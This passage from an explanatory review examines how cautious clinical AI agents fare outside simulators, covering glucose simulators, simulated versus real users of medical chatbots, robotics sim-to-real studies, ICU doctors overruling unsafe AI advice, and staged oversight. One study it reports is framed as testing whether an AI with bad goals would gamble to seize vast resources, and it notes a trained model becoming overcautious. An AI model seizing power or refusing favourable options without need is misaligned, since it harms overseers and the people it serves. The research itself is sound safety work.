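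The test was an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter clinically. A failure means that a clinically important error remained possible, but it doesn't prove that the simulated figure was wrong. The evidence on low glucose is mixed, because the low-glucose risk index, which gives deeper lows more weight, passed. But the measure that failed is one of the two that a study of cautious insulin dosing would rely on most.

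A simulator can be accurate overall and still badly underestimate how long a person spends with dangerously low glucose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it predicts a person's glucose will be in range for 85% of the day, above range for 13% and below range for 2%, and the true figures are 84%, 12% and 4%. The prediction for time in range is off by only one percentage point, but the person spends twice as long below range as predicted, an extra 29 minutes or so a day. Low glucose takes up so little of the day that even a large relative error in predicting it hardly changes the overall accuracy.

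A simulator's errors during ordinary hours tend to cancel, because it may predict glucose slightly too high after breakfast and slightly too low after dinner. Its errors in rare, extreme cases are more likely to be in the same direction, because leaving out skipped meals, unplanned exercise or insulin's stronger effect at low glucose makes its estimate of the danger too low each time.

Tuning an agent in the simulator can widen the gap between simulated and real results. The developer adjusts the agent until it avoids the low-glucose episodes the simulator can produce, so the episodes that remain for real patients are mostly of kinds the simulator leaves out. This is a particular problem for a risk-averse agent. An agent that minimises CVaR at 5% considers only the worst 5% of outcomes, so a close match between simulated and real time in range is almost no evidence that the simulator estimates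 the agent's objective accurately.

### Simulated patients and real users

Simulating patients who talk also means simulating how they decide what to tell an agent and what to do with its advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on the same cases. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

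The team recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios. Some participants consulted one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. In a third test, a language model played the participant and consulted the same three models in a total of 300 conversations.

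| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users consulting a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants consulting a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who consulted a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

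The simulated users did better than real users and were poor predictors of which scenarios would cause real users trouble. If simulated users did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users typically did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, simulated and real users' results showed no relationship. The simulated users' results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. A developer who saw all ten choose correctly could easily conclude that a scenario was safe when many real users would get it wrong.

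Information was lost both from participants to models and from models to participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations with real participants. In 16 of them, the opening message left out part of what the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but participants left roughly half of these correct suggestions out of their final answers. They had to choose among an average of 2.2 suggested conditions, only about a third of which were correct.

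The models also reacted to small differences in wording. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice, to seek emergency care.

Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, which may be the most important result for a study of caution. Those who consulted a model did not rate their cases as significantly more urgent than the control group did. An agent can give suitably cautious advice in a simulation and still have little effect on whether a person goes to hospital.

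Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. The team expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. The psychiatric-intake study described earlier tested a newer agent with psychiatrists playing patients. Psychiatrists know which symptoms matter, so the study doesn't establish how members of the public would fare.

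The comparison is also limited because the participants were acting out a written case, so they weren't in pain or afraid, and the simulated users had fairly simple instructions. Simulated patients designed to withhold facts or play down symptoms, like those in ResidencyRL, might predict real behaviour better. Showing this would take another case-by-case comparison of whether simulated and real users make the same mistakes. People's opinions of how realistic a simulated patient sounds, like those collected for MATRIX, can't replace that comparison.

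### Two robots outside the simulator

Two robotics studies each ran the same agent in a simulator and on a physical model of part of the body, which let them measure the sim-to-real gap directly. They are only analogies, because neither concerned patient monitoring or trained an agent to be cautious.

In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues trained an agent to steer a thin wire through blood vessels towards the brain, as specialists do to remove a clot causing a stroke. The agent controlled how the wire turned and how far it advanced. It reached its target in 81% of simulated runs, but in only 23% of 200 runs in a 3D-printed copy of a patient's vessels.

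The agent had trained without the friction, control delays and tracking errors of the physical set-up. Fischer and colleagues suggest that small errors built up over the long route. If the route had ten stages, an agent that got through each stage 98% of the time would complete it 82% of the time, but at 86% per stage it would complete only 22%. Mistakes add up in the same way for a clinical agent that makes a decision every hour. If it has a 1% chance of a mistake each time, 79% of days contain no mistakes, but at 3% only 48% do.

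The agent also could not recover from its mistakes, and every run in which it entered a wrong vessel on its own failed. Its successful runs were fast, so it could navigate well when nothing went wrong. A simulator that rarely puts an agent in trouble would not reveal this weakness. For a clinical agent, the equivalent test is to start some episodes just after a bad decision.

Thirteen participants, most of them specialists, then used the same agent in several forms of shared control. When they could switch it on and off freely, they reached the target in 97% of runs, compared with 95% when steering the robot without any AI and 100% when working by hand. So human control made up for the agent's weakness, but there is little sign that the agent improved on what the participants could do without it.

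Whether human involvement helped depended on which movement the participant controlled. Success stayed above 90% when the agent turned the wire and the participant advanced it, but fell to 38% when the roles were reversed, because the agent trapped the wire in the wrong vessel. Participants who controlled the forward movement could slow down or stop before a difficult branch. The nearest equivalent on a ward is giving an irreversible treatment. A simulated test of a supervised agent should therefore check whether the clinician can stop that step, since having a clinician involved may not be enough.

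The physical model represented one patient's anatomy and lacked blood flow, a pulse and flexible vessels, so results may differ further in a living patient.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SimRetract*, examined which parts of an agent's design matter when it leaves the simulator. Their robot takes over from a surgeon who is holding a retractor, an instrument that keeps tissue out of the way during surgery. They trained it on 1,500 simulated episodes and tested it in 50 simulated positions and 50 that two surgeons had set up on a model abdomen. They then removed one component of the design at a time and retrained the robot. In the table, "grasped" means the robot kept hold of the retractor after the surgeon let go, and "held" means the tissue also stayed where the surgeon had placed it.

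| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped by the real robot | Held by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without the instrument mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Without smooth movement | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without recovery training | 80% | 78% | 34% |

The mask blanks out everything in the camera image except the retractor. Removing it lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot. The simulated drop was three attempts out of 50, which could easily be chance, so a developer working only in the simulator might reasonably have removed the mask to simplify the system.

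The difference probably arose because the simulated backgrounds in the test resembled those in training, so relying on them did not hurt an agent's performance until it faced the real room, which looked different. A clinical agent could similarly come to rely on the layout of a simulated chart, or on simulated nurses always recording vital signs on the hour.

The simulator also ranked the designs inaccurately. Among the eight versions in the main comparison, the one without the mask came third in simulation and last on the real robot. The one without recovery training, which teaches the robot to correct a poor approach, came last in simulation and third on the real robot. With 50 attempts each, the simulated scores were too close together to support a firm ranking, but more attempts would not have fixed the problem with the mask. A simulated comparison of how cautious two clinical agents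 are could be wrong in the same way if the agents rely on different features of the simulator.

The results for recovery training show why the choice of measure matters. For the version without this training, the simulator predicted a grasping rate of 80%, close to the real rate of 78%. But the tissue stayed in place in only 34% of attempts, less than half the rate for the full design. The simulator had no soft tissue, so it could measure how far the instrument moved but not how that movement affected the surgeon's view. A simulated ward could likewise predict how often an agent calls a clinician without showing whether the calls help.

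### How clinicians respond to unsafe advice

The benefit of a call depends on what the person who answers it does, and most small environments assume that this person does the right thing. Even an accurate warning can do harm. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites a kidney-injury alert that performed well on stored records but made patients' outcomes worse in practice.

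The team, which includes several researchers from the AI Clinician project, tested how doctors handle dangerous AI advice. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation and could change the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

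The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92%, but this also counts doctors who let the advice stand and asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The senior colleague would probably have rejected the advice, though the experiment did not test this. In the remaining 8%, about six of 76 cases, the doctor neither stopped the unsafe advice nor asked for help.

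The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Unsafe advice should be much rarer than one in three on a real ward, so most of the recommendations doctors stopped there would be safe. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors with the same habits would stop about 17 of them and about 284 safe ones. The number of times clinicians overrule an agent is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

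Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. With so few cases, the true rate is uncertain, but a simulator that represents the clinician as deciding alone would leave out this kind of influence.

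Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that explanations are a weak safeguard. The doctors looked at the AI screen about 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the monitor or chart to find out what was wrong.

Conditions in the study probably made the doctors more alert than they would be on a ward. They had no time pressure, a third of the advice was unsafe, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that the extreme doses may have made unsafe advice easier to spot. A designer could still use the results to build a simulated clinician, for example one who stops 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice, and then try lower detection rates. Such a clinician would be more realistic than one who never makes a mistake, and an agent that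 relies on clinicians to catch its errors would no longer get a perfect safety score.

### From low stakes to high stakes

Developers can't let patients die to train a clinical agent, so they have to train it on simulated penalties or minor mistakes and hope that it will be just as careful when a life is at risk. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used written gambles to test whether risk aversion carries over in this way. They were interested in the non-medical question of whether an AI system with bad goals would accept a small, reliable payment for cooperating with people instead of taking a risk to seize much more.

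They trained models towards a specific degree of risk aversion, given by

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x),

where x is an amount in dollars and u is its value to the agent. This is the exponential utility described earlier, written for gains instead of costs. An agent that follows it values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it prefers a certain $40. But it also prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5, so refusing every gamble would be wrong.

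The training gambles had prizes of up to $100, while those in the most extreme test had astronomically large quantities of resources as prizes. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the cautious option in about 2% of these extreme gambles. After training on worked answers, it did so in about 70%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the rate to 52%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity raised it to 39%. Caution carried over to a large extent, but even the best versions took the reckless option about a third of the time.

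Difficulty in applying the rule does not explain these failures. Under the formula, a gain of $1,000 already provides nearly all the value any gain can, so when every prize is enormous, the agent only needs to choose the option with the better chance of winning something. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to judge answers, and it preferred correctly risk-averse reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. A model's ability to recognise cautious reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it will act cautiously.

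In a follow-up with newer models, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach caution as a general trait. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if they were always given that description. They then varied the form of the test. Some versions made the choice part of a longer task, some required the model to act through a software tool, and some replaced the numbers with words such as "likely".

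The best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time in these new formats, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on the gambles. Without a menu of options, the directly trained models often repeated the answer format from their training and put their whole budget on the gamble. On the Gemma models, however, direct training worked at least as well as character training. The larger character-trained Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down the favourable gamble in every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

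In the Gemma models, caution carried over strongly from money to computing time, but more weakly to lives saved and to other people's money. This is especially relevant to medicine because a clinical agent always takes risks on another person's behalf. The tests used written choices, most of which stated the probabilities, whereas a clinical agent usually has to estimate the chance of harm itself. The results show that caution can fail to carry over, but they don't measure how often this would happen on a ward.

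An experimenter can run a similar check in the earlier ward example. They tell the agent the penalties and train it with a penalty of at most 100 points for a missed deterioration, then raise that penalty to 1,000 points without further training. After an hour without an alarm, the chance of deterioration is 0.65%. At 100 points, an agent that minimises its expected penalty should call only when the chance exceeds 4.4%, so it should wait. At 1,000 points, the threshold falls to 0.4%, so it should call. If it still waits, its caution has not carried over to the higher penalty.

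The experimenter can check for excessive caution by multiplying every penalty by ten, including the penalty for a call. This leaves the threshold at 4.4%, so the agent should behave exactly as before. If it starts calling after silent hours, it is reacting to the size of the penalties rather than their ratio. This check does not suit agents with exponential utility, because their caution depends on the units used for the penalties.

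### What staged oversight can catch

An agent that is cautious in simulation may not be cautious with real patients, so hospitals and regulators can release it in stages, starting where mistakes do little harm. For example, an AI system might issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

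These stages are more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. The table gives the chance of at least one error during each period of full review, assuming errors are independent.

| True error rate | At least one error in 100 patients | At least one error in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

A fault that affects one patient in 20 will almost certainly appear while a physician can still stop the prescription. Faults this common would include many that simulators miss, such as confusion over an unfamiliar record format or a common way of describing symptoms. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 will probably not appear until the weekly-sample stage, when most prescriptions go out without review. For rare errors, the short list of treatments is probably the more important protection, because it limits the harm even if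 no one notices the mistake.

The figures in the table also depend on the physician recognising every error. If physicians caught only 83%, as the doctors in the simulated ward did, the chance of detecting an error with a true rate of 0.1% would fall to about 8% in 100 patients and 34% in 500. Physicians reviewing acne prescriptions could catch a higher or lower share, since the task is different.

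Physician review can also fail if the physician sees only what the system has recorded. Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues often left out information the model needed. An acne patient might fail to mention a pregnancy, which rules out some treatments, and the prescription would look correct to both the system and the physician. To find such omissions, someone would have to contact a sample of patients and take their histories again.
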